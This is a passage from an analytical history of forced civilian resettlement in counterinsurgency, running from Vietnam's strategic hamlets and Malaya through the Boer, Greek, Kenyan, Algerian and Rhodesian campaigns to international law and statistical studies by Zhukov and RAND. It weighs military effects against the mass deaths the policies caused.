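False reports hid the weak fences and let officials keep building when they should have stopped to train militia. Thompson himself became too optimistic. On 4 April 1963 he told Kennedy that the programme had gone "much better than anyone had expected", according to the American record in *Vietnam War: The Documents*. He suggested that, if progress continued, the United States could announce the withdrawal of about 1,000 men. Less than eight weeks later, Phillips called the apparent progress in most of the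 Delta "largely illusory".

Outside supply probably mattered less in 1963 than it did later. Thompson told Kennedy that only small numbers of people were coming in from North Vietnam, though they were highly capable, and that the Vietcong lacked the food and equipment to absorb many more. Sullivan described military supplies coming down the rivers from Cambodia into the Delta almost unhindered. But he also reported that the Vietcong there collected as much tax on rice, fish and charcoal as the government did, and could probably pay for the weapons they imported. An organisation with that much revenue could survive the loss of many villages.

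The best-supported causes of the collapse in Long An are that the hamlets were built too quickly and that local defence was weak. Resentment made defence harder, because men whom the government had forced to move and had not paid were unlikely to risk their lives defending the hamlets.

### Did the programme hurt the Vietcong?

The strategic hamlet programme may have weakened the insurgency for a time. The Communists admitted in their journal *Tien Phong*, which Time quoted, that the American build-up and the pacification of rural areas had "created great difficulty for the political struggle". Military pressure had forced the Vietcong to raise taxes and conscript more young people, which lost them some of the peasants' sympathy. The party had little reason to invent bad news for its own members. According to the catalogue summary of *Hunting the Viet Cong* (2022), Darren Poole argues that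 the programme and the wider American-backed campaign had begun to strangle the insurgency, and that in many areas the Vietcong were scavenging.

Statistics from the time support this. Thompson reported that defections had risen from 15–20 a week in early 1962 to 148 in one week of March 1963. By American estimates, the share of rural people under effective government control rose from 47 to 54 percent between July 1962 and April 1963, while the share in areas where the Vietcong were in control or had the upper hand fell from 23 to 14 percent. Near Ca Mau, in the far south, an army commander had moved 11,000 people into nine hamlets by May 1962. The Vietcong had not attacked any of the hamlets, and residents liked no longer paying Vietcong taxes.

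The control figures may have relied partly on the same provincial officials who exaggerated the number of hamlets. *Tien Phong*'s complaint is stronger evidence, but it does not single out the hamlets. American helicopters, advisers and weapons arrived in the same months, and any of them could have forced the Vietcong to tax and conscript more. The CIA's *Prospects in South Vietnam* (April 1963) estimated that communist progress had been "blunted", mainly because of American involvement, but found no persuasive sign that the Vietcong had been severely harmed. The programme may well have helped in 1962, but it did not weaken the Vietcong enough to prevent them from destroying hamlets across Long An a year later.

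The Pentagon Papers suggest that the idea may have been fatally flawed because it alienated the people it was meant to win over. But they call the theory "not proved", because officials ran the programme so badly and it ended so soon. That seems fair. South Vietnam's experience is good evidence against building thousands of weak hamlets in a hurry, but much weaker evidence about what a slower programme could have achieved.

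### Malaya and Vietnam compared

| | Malaya | South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Mainly Chinese squatters with no title to their land | Much of the rural population, some of whom had to leave family land and graves |
| Pace | 429 settlements by the end of 1951, after 19 months | 3,225 hamlets claimed by September 1962, after about 8 months |
| Order of areas | South to north at first, later district by district | Almost everywhere at once |
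| Insurgents | 7,000 to 8,000 guerrillas, mostly from one minority | About 25,000 regulars and 17,000 other guerrillas by late 1961, mostly from the majority |
| Local defence | 67,000 police and up to 250,000 home guards at the height of the war | Too few trained militia; in Long An, at most 50 squads for 219 hamlets |
| Supply from outside | Almost none | Organisers from North Vietnam and supplies by river from Cambodia |
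| Command | From 1952, one man over both the army and the civil service | Diem kept his generals and province chiefs as rivals |
| Time available | About ten years | Less than two years before the coup |

The table omits fence quality because some Malayan settlements in 1951 were hardly better defended than the hamlets Phillips saw. But Malaya's government faced a much smaller enemy and had the time and money to improve its settlements' defences. The Vietcong were strong enough to destroy poorly defended hamlets before anyone could strengthen them.

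This supports Thompson's original advice to start where the insurgents were weak and stay until villagers could defend themselves. That approach might have failed too, since the government would eventually have had to move into areas like Long An, against a stronger enemy than Malaya faced. But each hamlet would have had more time to train a militia before the Vietcong came.

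## What happened when other governments moved civilians?

Spain moved civilians in Cuba more than sixty years before Diem built his hamlets. General Valeriano Weyler, who took command there in 1896, ordered country people into towns the army could defend, a policy known as reconcentration. John Lawrence Tone, reviewing Andreas Stucki's *Las Guerras de Cuba* (2017), writes that conditions varied from town to town. Some slept in warehouses or in the open, and some could go out by day to farm. The army could not feed them all, and perhaps a tenth of Cuba's population died. Crahay (2025) estimates 150,000 to 400,000 deaths. By 1897 the rebels had lost most of western Cuba, so the policy achieved much of its military purpose. But it also turned people in Spain against the war and helped bring the United States into it in 1898, which ended Spanish rule.

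### South Africa, 1900–1902

By June 1900, British troops had taken the capitals of the two Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. The Boers, white farmers of mostly Dutch descent, fought on as mounted guerrillas and got their food, horses and news from farms. Lord Kitchener, who took command of the British army that November, set out to strip the countryside of supplies. His columns burned farms, killed or drove off livestock, and took the farm families to what the British called concentration camps. By late 1901, more than 100,000 white civilians were living in them. The army eventually held a similar number of Black Africans, many from the same farms, in separate camps.

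Kitchener also built about 8,000 small forts, called blockhouses, and joined them with barbed wire. Troops swept the land between the lines, and ships took captured fighters to prison camps as far away as Ceylon. The guerrillas held out for another eighteen months. About 20,000 were still in the field when their leaders accepted British terms on 31 May 1902.

Downes (2007), in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, studies the South African war to find out when governments can use violence against a whole group and still win, even though, as Kalyvas argues, it often backfires. Plakoudas (2015), in *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency*, summarises four conditions that Downes thinks must all hold:

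- The population that the government targets is small.
- The fighting covers a small area.
- The insurgents are cut off from allies abroad.
- Local people are already firmly committed to the insurgents.

The last condition makes sense because a community that already supports the rebels has few neutral people whom indiscriminate violence could drive to their side. The Boers met most of the conditions. They were few, the men still fighting in 1901 were very determined, and British troops had cut the Boers' railway link to the coast through Mozambique in September 1900. But the area was not small, since the two republics together were larger than modern Germany. The blockhouses partly made up for this by dividing the land into pieces that troops could sweep.

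It is less clear that the camps themselves helped. A family on a working farm could feed the guerrillas, but it needed food itself once soldiers had burned the farm and taken the animals. In December 1901 Kitchener told his columns to stop bringing in women and children and leave them with the guerrillas. A historian quoted in Knowledge (XXG)'s *Second Boer War concentration camps* argues that this greatly handicapped the fighters. If so, the camps had been helping the guerrillas by taking in families they would otherwise have had to support. Kreienbaum, a historian of colonial concentration camps, notes that the camps had not ended the war by the end of 1901, and that Lord Milner, Britain's High Commissioner in South Africa, called them a mistake.

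The camps also put pressure on the fighters by making their families suffer. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume on civilians in wartime, news and even rumours of this suffering made men think seriously about whether to go on. When Boer delegates voted for peace, the reasons they gave included the ruin of their farms and the deaths in the camps. In Schelling's terms, this was coercion rather than brute force. The farm burning and the blockhouses probably did more than the camps to stop supplies.

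About 28,000 white people died in the camps, nearly four-fifths of them children, mostly from diseases such as measles and typhoid. Officials recorded about 14,000 deaths in the camps for Black Africans, but their records were poor, and later estimates are around 20,000 or higher. Many of these deaths were avoidable. Emily Hobhouse, an English welfare campaigner, publicised conditions in the white camps in 1901. Death rates in those camps fell steeply after civilian officials took over and improved food, water and medical care.

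Britain annexed both republics but restored self-government within five years. In 1910 the former Boer general Louis Botha became the first prime minister of the Union of South Africa, a self-governing country within the British Empire. Britain had kept the territory but given most of the power in it to the men it had fought. Black people had also died in the camps, but almost all Black South Africans still could not vote.

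### Greece, 1946–1949

The Greek government moved a larger share of its people than the British did in Malaya. *Population transfers in counter-insurgency* (Plakoudas 2016) puts the share at more than 10 percent of the population, and Plakoudas's earlier article gives a figure of over 700,000 people. Most came from mountain villages where the communist guerrillas, the Democratic Army of Greece, got food and recruits. The villagers went to towns and makeshift camps that the government's army controlled. The total probably includes many people who fled the fighting without being ordered to, as some did in Uganda.

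The government also imprisoned and executed thousands of suspected communists. Plakoudas calls this profiling, because officials suspected whole social groups and treated everyone in them alike. From 1947 the United States supplied weapons, money and advisers, and the Greek army grew to many times the size of the guerrilla force, which peaked at around 25,000.

Emptying the villages hurt the guerrillas most by leaving them fewer people to recruit. By 1948 they relied heavily on conscription, and they could not conscript villagers who had left. They also had fewer people to reach with propaganda. Yet they kept up their strength for some time with the help of camps, hospitals and supplies across the northern borders, in Albania, Yugoslavia and Bulgaria. Under their party leader, Nikos Zachariadis, they also began to hold fixed positions in the mountains near those borders, which strongly favored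 an army with artillery and aircraft.

The guerrillas then lost their most important sanctuary, Yugoslavia. Its leader, Tito, split with Stalin in 1948, partly because of the Greek war, according to the Hoover Institution. The Greek communists sided with Stalin, and in July 1949 Tito announced that he was closing the border. In August the Greek army took the guerrillas' last strongholds, in the Grammos and Vitsi mountains, and the survivors retreated into Albania.

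The timing suggests that Tito's decision was only part of the explanation, though some accounts treat it as decisive. The army had already destroyed the guerrillas in the Peloponnese, in the far south, by the spring of 1949. They had no land border to escape across, so Yugoslavia's policy made little difference to them. The army combined a naval blockade there with mass arrests of suspected helpers just before its offensive. In the north, the guerrillas had survived two years of evacuations while the border stayed open, as Zhukov's model would predict for a rebellion with plenty of outside resources.

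The evacuees lived in very poor conditions and depended heavily on relief agencies. Historians have not agreed on how many died because of the move, rather than because of the fighting or the general poverty of a country that had just been through a famine.

The Greek government won politically as well as militarily. It stayed in power, banned the Communist party until 1974, and let most villagers go home once the fighting stopped. The evacuations were meant to be temporary, which may have made them easier to bear than the permanent moves in Malaya. Greece's rulers were also Greeks with considerable support, so the war could not end with the government leaving, as colonial wars often did.

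### Kenya, from 1954

Mau Mau was a rebellion in central Kenya, mainly among the Kikuyu, over the land white settlers had taken and the political power they held. Britain declared an emergency in October 1952. In June 1954 officials decided to move the rural Kikuyu, and many of the related Embu and Meru, from scattered homesteads into guarded villages, a policy they called villagisation. Within about eighteen months they had moved roughly a million people into some 800 villages. This was nearly twice as many people as the British resettled in Malaya, in about half the time.

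The villagers were mostly women and children, according to *Mapping Women's Memories of Britain's Forced Resettlement Scheme in Late Colonial Kenya*. Many of the men were in detention, in the forests with the rebels or away at work. Guards made people build the new villages and dig a ditch about 50 miles long, lined with sharpened stakes, between the farmland and the forest. The guards also enforced long curfews that kept people from their fields. Officials also presented this system as a way to develop the countryside, and *Violent Reform* (Rebisz, 2021) examines how humanitarian organisations became involved in it.

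Two months before villagisation began, troops sealed off Nairobi and detained more than 20,000 people in Operation Anvil. The city had been the rebels' main source of money, recruits and ammunition. By November 1954 the forest fighters were already on the defensive, and they grew much weaker over the next two years. The British captured the rebels' best-known commander, Dedan Kimathi, in October 1956, and the army withdrew from the campaign soon afterwards.

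The villages probably sped up this decline by making it hard for women to carry food to the forest. But Anvil, the army's patrols and the recruitment of captured rebels to hunt their former comrades all came at nearly the same time. Mau Mau was also unusually easy to isolate. It had no foreign backer, no sanctuary and few modern guns, and the British had many Kikuyu allies. More than 90 percent of the 13,000 dead and injured whom the government acknowledged were Kikuyu, Embu or Meru, and other people from central Kenya killed most of those who died.

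Scholars disagree widely about how many civilians died. Working from gaps in the census figures, the historian Caroline Elkins suggested that as many as 300,000 Kikuyu might have died. The demographer John Blacker used women's reports of how many of their children had survived to estimate that there were 50,000 more deaths than he would have expected without the war. About 26,000 of these were children, who died mainly because of villagisation, and 7,000 were women. Blacker gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000 and admitted that his data were fragile. His estimate is still more believable, because it rests on what families reported and not on comparing growth rates between ethnic groups whose birth and death rates already differed. Even by his lower estimate, thousands of children died in villages that officials described as protective. *Mau Mau Uprising* records a disagreement over the villages'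 purpose, in which the broadcaster David Elstein called them protection and the historian David Anderson called them punishment.

Kenya became independent in December 1963. Its first leader was Jomo Kenyatta, whom the British had imprisoned for allegedly running Mau Mau. British officials had not planned to leave so soon when they built the villages. The forest fighters did not take power, however. Land reform during the Emergency had rewarded Kikuyu who stayed loyal, and many of them did well after independence. Kenyatta also kept close ties with Britain. By defeating the rebels, the British gained some influence over who governed after them, although they were not able to stay.

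### Algeria, from the mid-1950s

The French army began emptying mountain villages soon after the National Liberation Front (FLN) launched its war for independence in November 1954, starting in the Aurès, a mountain region in eastern Algeria where the FLN had strong support. According to The Funambulist's *Aurès, Algeria*, most of those mountains became exclusion zones, and the army moved the people it expelled into camps outside them. French officials believed the region had rebelled partly because it had so few administrators, so they saw the camps as a chance to govern people they had previously neglected.

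Regroupment in Algeria began in one region and spread across the country. *Regroupement camps in the Algerian War* puts the number of people displaced between 1957 and 1961 at two to three million. By late 1960, more than 1,150 camps held 2.1 million people, almost a quarter of Algeria's population. Regroupment was much harsher in Algeria than in Malaya. Soldiers often demolished the old villages so that neither their owners nor the FLN could use them.

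In February 1959 Michel Rocard, a young finance inspector who later became prime minister, sent a confidential report on the camps to Paul Delouvrier, the head of the French administration in Algeria. Somebody leaked it to the French press, according to Jadaliyya's *Photographing Confinement*. Rocard reported a rule of thumb, which he had heard from people who worked in the camps, that about one child died every two days in a camp of 1,000 people. That is about 180 deaths a year. The rate was appalling even if it applied only to the worst camps. It cannot have applied to every camp, since across two million people it would have killed 360,000 children a year.

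Delouvrier ordered a halt to regrouping. Time's report from that period, *Algeria A Million Uprooted*, describes tents inside barbed wire and desert nomads dying by the hundreds. It quotes an officer who complained that nobody had looked at these people's poverty until the army brought them down from the hills. Time counted about a million uprooted people, and less than two years later the camps held twice that number. Better counting may explain some of the difference, but the army clearly kept filling camps after the order to stop.

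Delouvrier also tried to turn the better camps into permanent villages. McDougall, in *The Impossible Republic*, describes the opening of one near Oran in December 1960, nineteen months before France left Algeria. The camp had been called "El Ouennane number 3" and became the "village de l'Ain", after a district in eastern France whose residents had raised 22 million old francs towards new houses.

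The camps were one part of a larger campaign. France had more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria, used torture to break the FLN's network in the capital, and fortified the borders, which kept out reinforcements. In 1959 and 1960 General Maurice Challe sent mobile forces through one mountain region after another, roughly halving the FLN's strength inside the country. Empty villages helped his troops, who could attack anyone they found there, much as Ugandan soldiers later did. France used these measures together, so historians cannot say how much the camps alone contributed.

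*Regroupement camps in the Algerian War* estimates that almost 200,000 people died in the camps, a third of them babies under a year old. The number is uncertain because many camps kept no proper records. Hunger was a major cause, because families had lost their fields and herds and the army had rarely arranged enough food or work to replace them.

Algeria became independent in July 1962, after more than 99 percent of voters chose independence in a referendum. Some may have voted for it out of prudence, because everyone knew by then that the French were leaving and the FLN would take over. But in December 1960, while French troops still controlled the streets, huge crowds had come out for the FLN in Algiers and other cities. Years of separation had reduced what civilians could give the guerrillas but had not made French rule more popular. Despite victories over guerrillas in the mountains,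 President Charles de Gaulle gave up Algeria because the war was still dividing France and damaging it abroad, and because he thought the country could not keep paying for it.

### Rhodesia, 1973–1979

In 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain. In December 1972 guerrillas of the Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU) began a new campaign in the north-east, and over the next two years the government moved villagers there "behind the wire". It built two kinds of settlement. *New security measures*, a report sympathetic to the guerrillas, explains that a consolidated village was only a group of huts brought closer together, whereas a protected village had a permanent armed guard. The guard also made protected villages more attractive targets.

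The journalist Robin Wright visited a protected village at Fort Mopani, less than two miles from Mozambique, and thought it could pass for a detention camp. Officials told her such villages defended local people from attack. One minister put the number of people moved along the frontier at 175,000 to 200,000 and called the moves voluntary. The programme kept growing. In June 1977 the government counted 145 protected villages and 40 consolidated ones, while a Catholic human rights commission counted 203 protected villages, according to Weapons and Warfare. Churches estimated that more than half a million people lived in them.

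The move ruined many families. In 1976 researchers from the University of Rhodesia asked 38 people in two protected villages what had happened to their animals. *Zimbabwe protected villages* reports that the 38 had lost 516 of their roughly 580 "large stock units", or 89 percent, counting a cow as one unit and a goat as a fifth. More than half of the lost stock had strayed or been stolen, and the government had taken a quarter. The sample is small and comes from one district, but a family that lost nine-tenths of its livestock had lost most of its savings and had good reason to blame the people who moved it.

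The government also rationed food, mined parts of the border and raided guerrilla camps abroad. Its troops usually won when they could find the guerrillas. From 1976 a new Guard Force took over the protected villages, but by the end of that year only 2,500 of its African recruits had finished their four weeks of military training. That would be about 17 guards for each of the 145 villages, and they had to watch the fence day and night, search people at the gate and fight off attacks.

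Meanwhile the war was growing. Mozambique became independent from Portugal in June 1975, and its new government let ZANU use bases along its border with Rhodesia, which was more than 1,000 kilometres long. ZANU could train thousands of recruits there in safety, including young people who had walked out of Rhodesia to join. The number of guerrillas inside Rhodesia rose from a few hundred in the mid-1970s to more than 10,000 in 1979. Fenced villages could do little to cut off fighters who got their training, weapons and often their food in another country. By 1978 a transitional government that included Black leaders was opening many of the villages.

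The war as a whole killed at least 20,000 people. Nobody has produced a reliable figure for deaths caused by the protected villages, though doctors and churches reported hunger and disease in them.

White rule ended with a negotiated settlement in December 1979. In the elections that followed, Robert Mugabe's wing of ZANU won 57 of the 80 seats open to Black voters. It did extremely well in the north and east, where the government had built most of the protected villages. Guerrillas intimidated voters in some of these districts, so the vote is an imperfect measure of sympathy, but it shows that the villages had not broken ZANU's hold there.

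### Why did military success not last?

| | Civilians moved | Deaths linked to the move | Insurgents | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Much of the rural population | 150,000–400,000 | Lost most of the west | Spain lost Cuba in 1898 |
| South Africa | Over 200,000 | About 28,000 white and 14,000 to over 20,000 Black people | Surrendered in 1902 | British rule, with Boer leaders soon in office |
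| Greece | Over 700,000 | No agreed figure | Defeated in 1949 | Government stayed in power |
| Kenya | About 1 million | 30,000–60,000 from the whole war by Blacker's estimate; claims of up to 300,000 | Largely defeated by 1956 | Britain left in 1963 |
| Algeria | 2–3 million | Almost 200,000 | Badly weakened inside the country | France left in 1962 |
| Rhodesia | 175,000 to over 500,000 | No agreed figure | Grew rapidly after 1975 | White rule ended in 1980 |

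Only Rhodesia's guerrillas grew stronger while the government moved civilians, and they had a large and secure sanctuary. Greece's guerrillas had one too until 1949. The FLN also had bases abroad, but the French kept most of the fighters there from getting back into Algeria. Foreign bases therefore seem to have mattered most when guerrillas could cross the border freely. Six well-known wars are not enough to prove this, especially since every government used several other methods at the same time.

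The political results depended on other things, including whether the colonial power planned to stay. In Kenya and Algeria it had promised to stay, and most people there did not want it to. Resettlement could not change that. In Algeria and Cuba, the suffering caused by resettlement also gave opponents of the war at home and abroad one of their best arguments. In Malaya, Britain had already promised self-government, so it could defeat the guerrillas and then leave on terms that its allies there accepted.

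The deaths had similar causes almost everywhere. Armies moved people faster than they could house and feed them, often after destroying the crops and animals those people lived on, and crowding spread disease. The worst case that Plakoudas describes is Italian-ruled Libya, where the army marched more than half of the nomads of Cyrenaica across the desert to camps between 1928 and 1932. Two-fifths of them died within three years, and the Italians crushed the rebellion. Nothing comparable happened in Malaya, where the government could afford to feed and compensate the people it moved.

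### What does the law now forbid?

When Kitchener burned Boer farms, Britain had already signed the Hague Convention of 1899, which banned collective punishment. But no treaty dealt specifically with moving civilians in a civil war until Additional Protocol II to the Geneva Conventions (*1977 Geneva Protocol II*, 1977). Article 17 forbids anyone to order the displacement of civilians for reasons related to the conflict unless the civilians' own security or "imperative military reasons" demand it. A government that relies on either exception must take all possible measures to give people satisfactory shelter, hygiene, health, safety and food. The article also forbids, without exception, forcing civilians out of their own territory for reasons connected with the conflict.

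Every government in these cases could have claimed an exception. Officials in Kenya and Rhodesia said they were protecting villagers, and French officers had military reasons for emptying the Aurès. But the word "imperative" sets a high standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its commentary on the Protocol that political motives cannot meet it, and gives the example of moving people to control a dissident ethnic group more effectively. Villagisation in Kenya came close to this. Clearing a village before a battle is much easier to defend. Helou (2018) notes in *Customary IHL* that states also accept such evacuations only for as long as the conditions that justified them last. A plan like Malaya's, intended from the start to resettle people permanently, would therefore be hard to defend even if the first move were lawful.

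The Protocol binds only states that have joined it, and it covers only civil wars in which the rebels control enough territory to carry out sustained operations. A government facing a few hundred guerrillas might argue that the Protocol does not apply, although many lawyers think the ban on forced displacement now binds all states under customary international law.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a breach of this rule a war crime. Article 8(2)(e)(viii) covers "ordering the displacement of the civilian population" for reasons related to a civil war, and repeats the same two exceptions. The word "ordering" is disputed because soldiers can empty a district by shelling it, without telling anyone to leave. Willms describes how lawyers for Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general on trial at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, argued that the prosecution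 would have to prove an order for forced movement in a civil war. That defence is usually harder to make for resettlement campaigns, since a government that wants half a million people to move has to tell them where to go. In 2019 the International Criminal Court convicted Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander, of ordering the displacement of civilians.

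## How often does separation succeed across many wars?

Governments uprooted civilians in 90 of the 307 counterinsurgency campaigns since 1816 that Zhukov counted, or nearly a third. Those 90 cases are split about evenly between democracies and autocracies. The United States has the most, with 13 campaigns, 11 of them against Native Americans whom it forced onto reservations. Russia and the Soviet Union have 11, and Britain and China have five each.

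Zhukov's count is a fair guide to how often governments drive civilians from their homes, but it overstates how often they have tried anything like the Briggs Plan. Of the 90 entries in the full list in his online appendix, 24 are for scorched earth or ethnic cleansing, and only about 20 are for protected villages, strategic hamlets or something similar. South Vietnam's hamlets account for three entries, because he treats the American and Vietnamese campaigns separately and splits the Vietnamese one in 1965. The list also misses many cases that Lichtenheld later found.

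In *A Cross-National Analysis of Forced Population Resettlement in Counterinsurgency Campaigns*, Böhmelt, Dworschak and colleagues (2020) used Zhukov's list to study which governments resettle people. They found resettlement in 48 of 135 campaigns since 1945. Foreign occupiers used it in 17 of their 33 campaigns, and other governments in 31 of 102. The gap widened when the researchers adjusted for trade, terrain, army size and other differences. They estimate that a typical occupier has a 61 percent chance of resettling people, against 23 percent for a similar government that is not an occupier. They think this is because outsiders know less about who supports the rebels, and so find it harder to punish or reward the right people.

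They also report that governments resettle more when rebels have help from abroad. The predicted chance is 32 percent when rebels have both foreign aid and a sanctuary, and 17 percent when they have neither. This result is much weaker. The difference is barely significant, and the raw numbers do not rise steadily with the amount of help:

| Rebels' outside support | Campaigns | With resettlement |
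|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 15 (32%) |
| Aid or a sanctuary | 39 | 7 (18%) |
| Aid and a sanctuary | 49 | 26 (53%) |

When the researchers dropped outside support from the model, it predicted resettlement about as well as before in campaigns they had held back for testing. Dropping foreign occupation made the predictions clearly worse. But Lichtenheld found the same link between outside support and resettlement in his own data, so it probably isn't a coincidence.

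### Why win rates mislead

Foreign occupiers also lose more often, according to research by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson that Böhmelt and colleagues cite. Rebels with foreign weapons and a safe place to rest are harder to beat too. Governments that resettle civilians therefore tend to start with worse chances than those that don't, so a simple comparison of their win rates mixes the effect of resettlement with the difficulty of the war.

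An invented example shows how badly a simple comparison of win rates can mislead. Governments fight 100 easy wars and 100 hard ones. Without resettlement, they win 70 percent of the easy wars and 30 percent of the hard ones. Resettlement raises their chances by ten percentage points in both. They resettle people in 10 of the easy wars and 60 of the hard ones. They win 32 of those 70 wars, or 46 percent, and 75 of the other 130, or 58 percent. Resettlement therefore appears to make defeat more likely, even though it helped in both kinds of war.

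The bias can also make resettlement look better than it is. Moving people takes troops, transport and money, so the weakest governments, which would probably lose whatever they did, may never attempt it. Lichtenheld's finding that governments won less often when they relocated civilians could therefore understate or overstate how effective relocation is.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a single war in which one government moved people out of some districts but not others. The best such study is Zhukov's work on Soviet Ukraine.

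### Soviet Ukraine, 1943–1955

The Ukrainian Insurgent Army formed in late 1942, under German occupation, to fight for an independent Ukraine. It turned to guerrilla warfare as the Red Army retook the country. Its fighters killed people who joined the police, paid Soviet taxes or voted in Soviet elections, and left their bodies in public with written warnings. The Soviet security police, the NKVD, had few informers and often attacked the wrong people. Archival records suggest that up to three-quarters of the 107,792 people the NKVD killed or captured in 1944 were unarmed.

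Deportation was part of the campaign from the start, and over a decade the Soviet authorities removed more than 266,000 people. Moscow often set quotas, based partly on how much labour distant regions needed. In September 1947 it ordered 20,000 families sent to coal-mining areas in the Far East, and the police exceeded the order by more than 6,000. Local officials listed the families of suspected rebels, but also kept a reserve of people with no connection to the rebels in case they couldn't find enough of those families. In a series of operations that October, suspected rebels' families made up between 32 and 59 percent of the households deported. Those figures probably overstate how well the police chose, since they often classed a family as rebel only because it could not account for a missing man.

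Zhukov collected 17,171 events from declassified police and party reports and from the insurgents' own papers. Of these, 6,190 were rebel attacks and 10,981 were government operations, 997 of which involved deportation. He grouped the operations by district and week, which gave him 957 cases in which the Soviets deported people and 4,251 in which they used only ordinary methods, such as raids, sweeps and ambushes.

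The two groups of districts differed. The estimated chance that an operation would include deportation was 43 percent where the rebels inflicted more selective violence than the Soviets did, and 17 percent where the Soviets had the advantage. Officials were deporting people mainly from places where the war was going badly for the Soviets, which is the same selection problem on a smaller scale.

To deal with it, Zhukov estimated how likely deportation was in each case from the district's records. He included recent violence by both sides and how selective it was, the distance to a railway, the number of local party councils, farmland, the date, and whether neighbouring districts were deporting people. He then paired each deportation with an ordinary operation that had been almost equally likely to involve one. Most deportations had no close match, which left 160 pairs. For each case he counted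 rebel attacks in the same district over the 12 weeks before and the 12 weeks after.

| | Average attacks, 12 weeks before | Average attacks, 12 weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 1.61 | 1.72 | +7% |
| Deportation | 1.72 | 1.05 | −38.9% |

After adjusting further for remaining differences between the pairs, Zhukov estimates that deportation reduced attacks by 47 percent, with a margin of error from 24 to 63 percent. That amounts to less than one attack per district over three months, because most districts had few attacks to begin with.

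Zhukov's raw averages also understate the apparent effect of deportation by more than half, because they ignore the circumstances in which officials chose it. Across the full set of 5,208 cases, the unadjusted regression results in his appendix imply that districts had about 17 percent fewer attacks after deportations than after ordinary operations. When he adjusts for those circumstances, the difference grows to about 39 percent.

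### How far to trust the Ukrainian result

The finding that attacks fell is fairly secure, but the size of the fall is less certain. Zhukov repeated the analysis with ten ways of matching cases, and attacks fell in all of them. The method he chose for the main article gives the largest fall, 0.63 attacks per district, while the method that made the two groups most alike gives 0.34. He also tried to correct for unrecorded differences between districts, but these checks add little confidence. One of them implies that deportation prevented more than 20 attacks in the average district, which is impossible in places that averaged fewer than two.

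Matching can account only for recorded factors. A local commander might have known that a rebel band was about to leave, or might have planned to station more troops in a district after the deportation. Large deportations also brought in extra personnel, who stayed for up to a month and could have discouraged attacks. Their presence can't fully explain the drop in attacks, because the drop became clear only when Zhukov looked at periods longer than six weeks. Over shorter periods, a burst of attacks right after a deportation may have hidden it. Collectivisation might also help explain the drop. The Soviets were forcing farmers into collective farms at the time, which gave officials more control over grain, and Zhukov's matching accounts for farmland but not for how far collectivisation had gone.

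The matched pairs also include only about a sixth of the Soviet deportation cases, and these were unusual. In the typical case, the Soviets were deporting people from more than a third of neighbouring districts in the same week. Among the matched cases, that share was about a sixth. The results therefore provide little evidence about the big waves of deportation that covered whole regions at once.

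They also don't show that the insurgency as a whole shrank by anything like 47 percent. Rebels who lost their suppliers in one district could have moved to the next. If they moved into a comparison district, attacks would have fallen in one half of the pair and risen in the other, and both changes would have made deportation look more effective. The kind of violence may also have changed. Members of the government's forces made up about 14 percent of the people the rebels killed after the smallest deportations, but only about 3 percent after the largest, so the remaining violence fell even more heavily on civilians.

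It is also unclear why deportation worked. In Zhukov's model, explained earlier, a government that is behind in selective violence may have to move most of the civilians in an area. The average Soviet operation moved about 0.9 percent of a district's population, and the largest about 8 percent. Zhukov found fewer attacks after larger operations, as the model predicts, but removing about 1 percent of the population can't have done much to shrink the pool of possible recruits. Repeated operations would have added up, though probably not fast enough to explain a change within 12 weeks.

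Two other explanations seem more likely. Despite their mistakes, the police may have deported enough real suppliers to hurt the local rebels. Or deportation may have frightened the people who stayed. Officials had warned families in writing that they would suffer if a missing relative did not report to the authorities, so a fighter whose neighbours had just been deported to Siberia had a strong reason to surrender before his own family followed. Deportation would then have worked by coercion, even though the police planned each operation in secret. Neither explanation fits Malaya well, because the British moved nearly all the squatters, guilty or not, and settled them close to their old homes.

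Few governments could copy the Soviet method. Soviet citizens needed a permit to live anywhere, and faced up to two years in prison if they moved without one. By 1948, 12,877 deported Ukrainians had tried to escape, and the police had caught two-thirds of them. Many more deportees would escape from a government without these controls, and a government that answered to voters or allies would find it hard to keep deporting people for ten years.

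### RAND's comparison of whole wars

Winning the war ultimately matters more to a government than reducing attacks in one district. RAND's *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* examines the outcomes of the 30 most recent insurgencies that had ended, all of which began after 1977. Governments won eight and lost 22, with each mixed outcome counted as a win for whichever side did better. The researchers recorded what each government did in the decisive phase of its war and tested 20 approaches to counterinsurgency against the results. The table gives their figures for resettlement and for reducing tangible support.

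| What the government did | Wars lost | Wars won |
|---|---|---|
| Moved civilians to control them | 8 | 1 |
| Did not move civilians | 14 | 7 |
| Met at least three of ten tests for reducing tangible support | 0 | 8 |
| Met fewer than three | 22 | 0 |

Governments that resettled civilians won one of nine wars, while governments that did not won one in three. The one success was Turkey's war against the Kurdistan Workers' Party between 1984 and 1999. RAND called this overall record "strong evidence against" resettlement as governments had practised it.

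That is too strong, because if resettlement made no difference, chance alone would produce one win or none among nine wars about a fifth of the time. The figure also depends on definitions. Zhukov's list includes Croatia and Sierra Leone, two more of RAND's eight winners, but his looser definition would also add several losers. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how hard the wars were.

The researchers also wanted to test something closer to the Malayan version. They planned to record whether the government compensated people properly and improved their lives, but dropped the question because they could not find a single case where it had. Their result is therefore about resettlement without decent compensation. The lack of evidence on the better version is a poor defence of the policy, because none of the nine governments that tried resettlement managed to carry that version out.

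The split for tangible support looks perfect partly because of how the researchers measured it. Their ten tests include whether the government disrupted the insurgents' recruiting, money, equipment and intelligence, and whether help from inside and outside the country fell. Another test is whether the insurgents failed to maintain their numbers, which is close to a description of losing. A rebellion collapsing for some other reason will also lose recruits and donors, so the loss of support may be a result of defeat as well as a cause. The researchers also chose the threshold of three after seeing which number best separated wins from losses.

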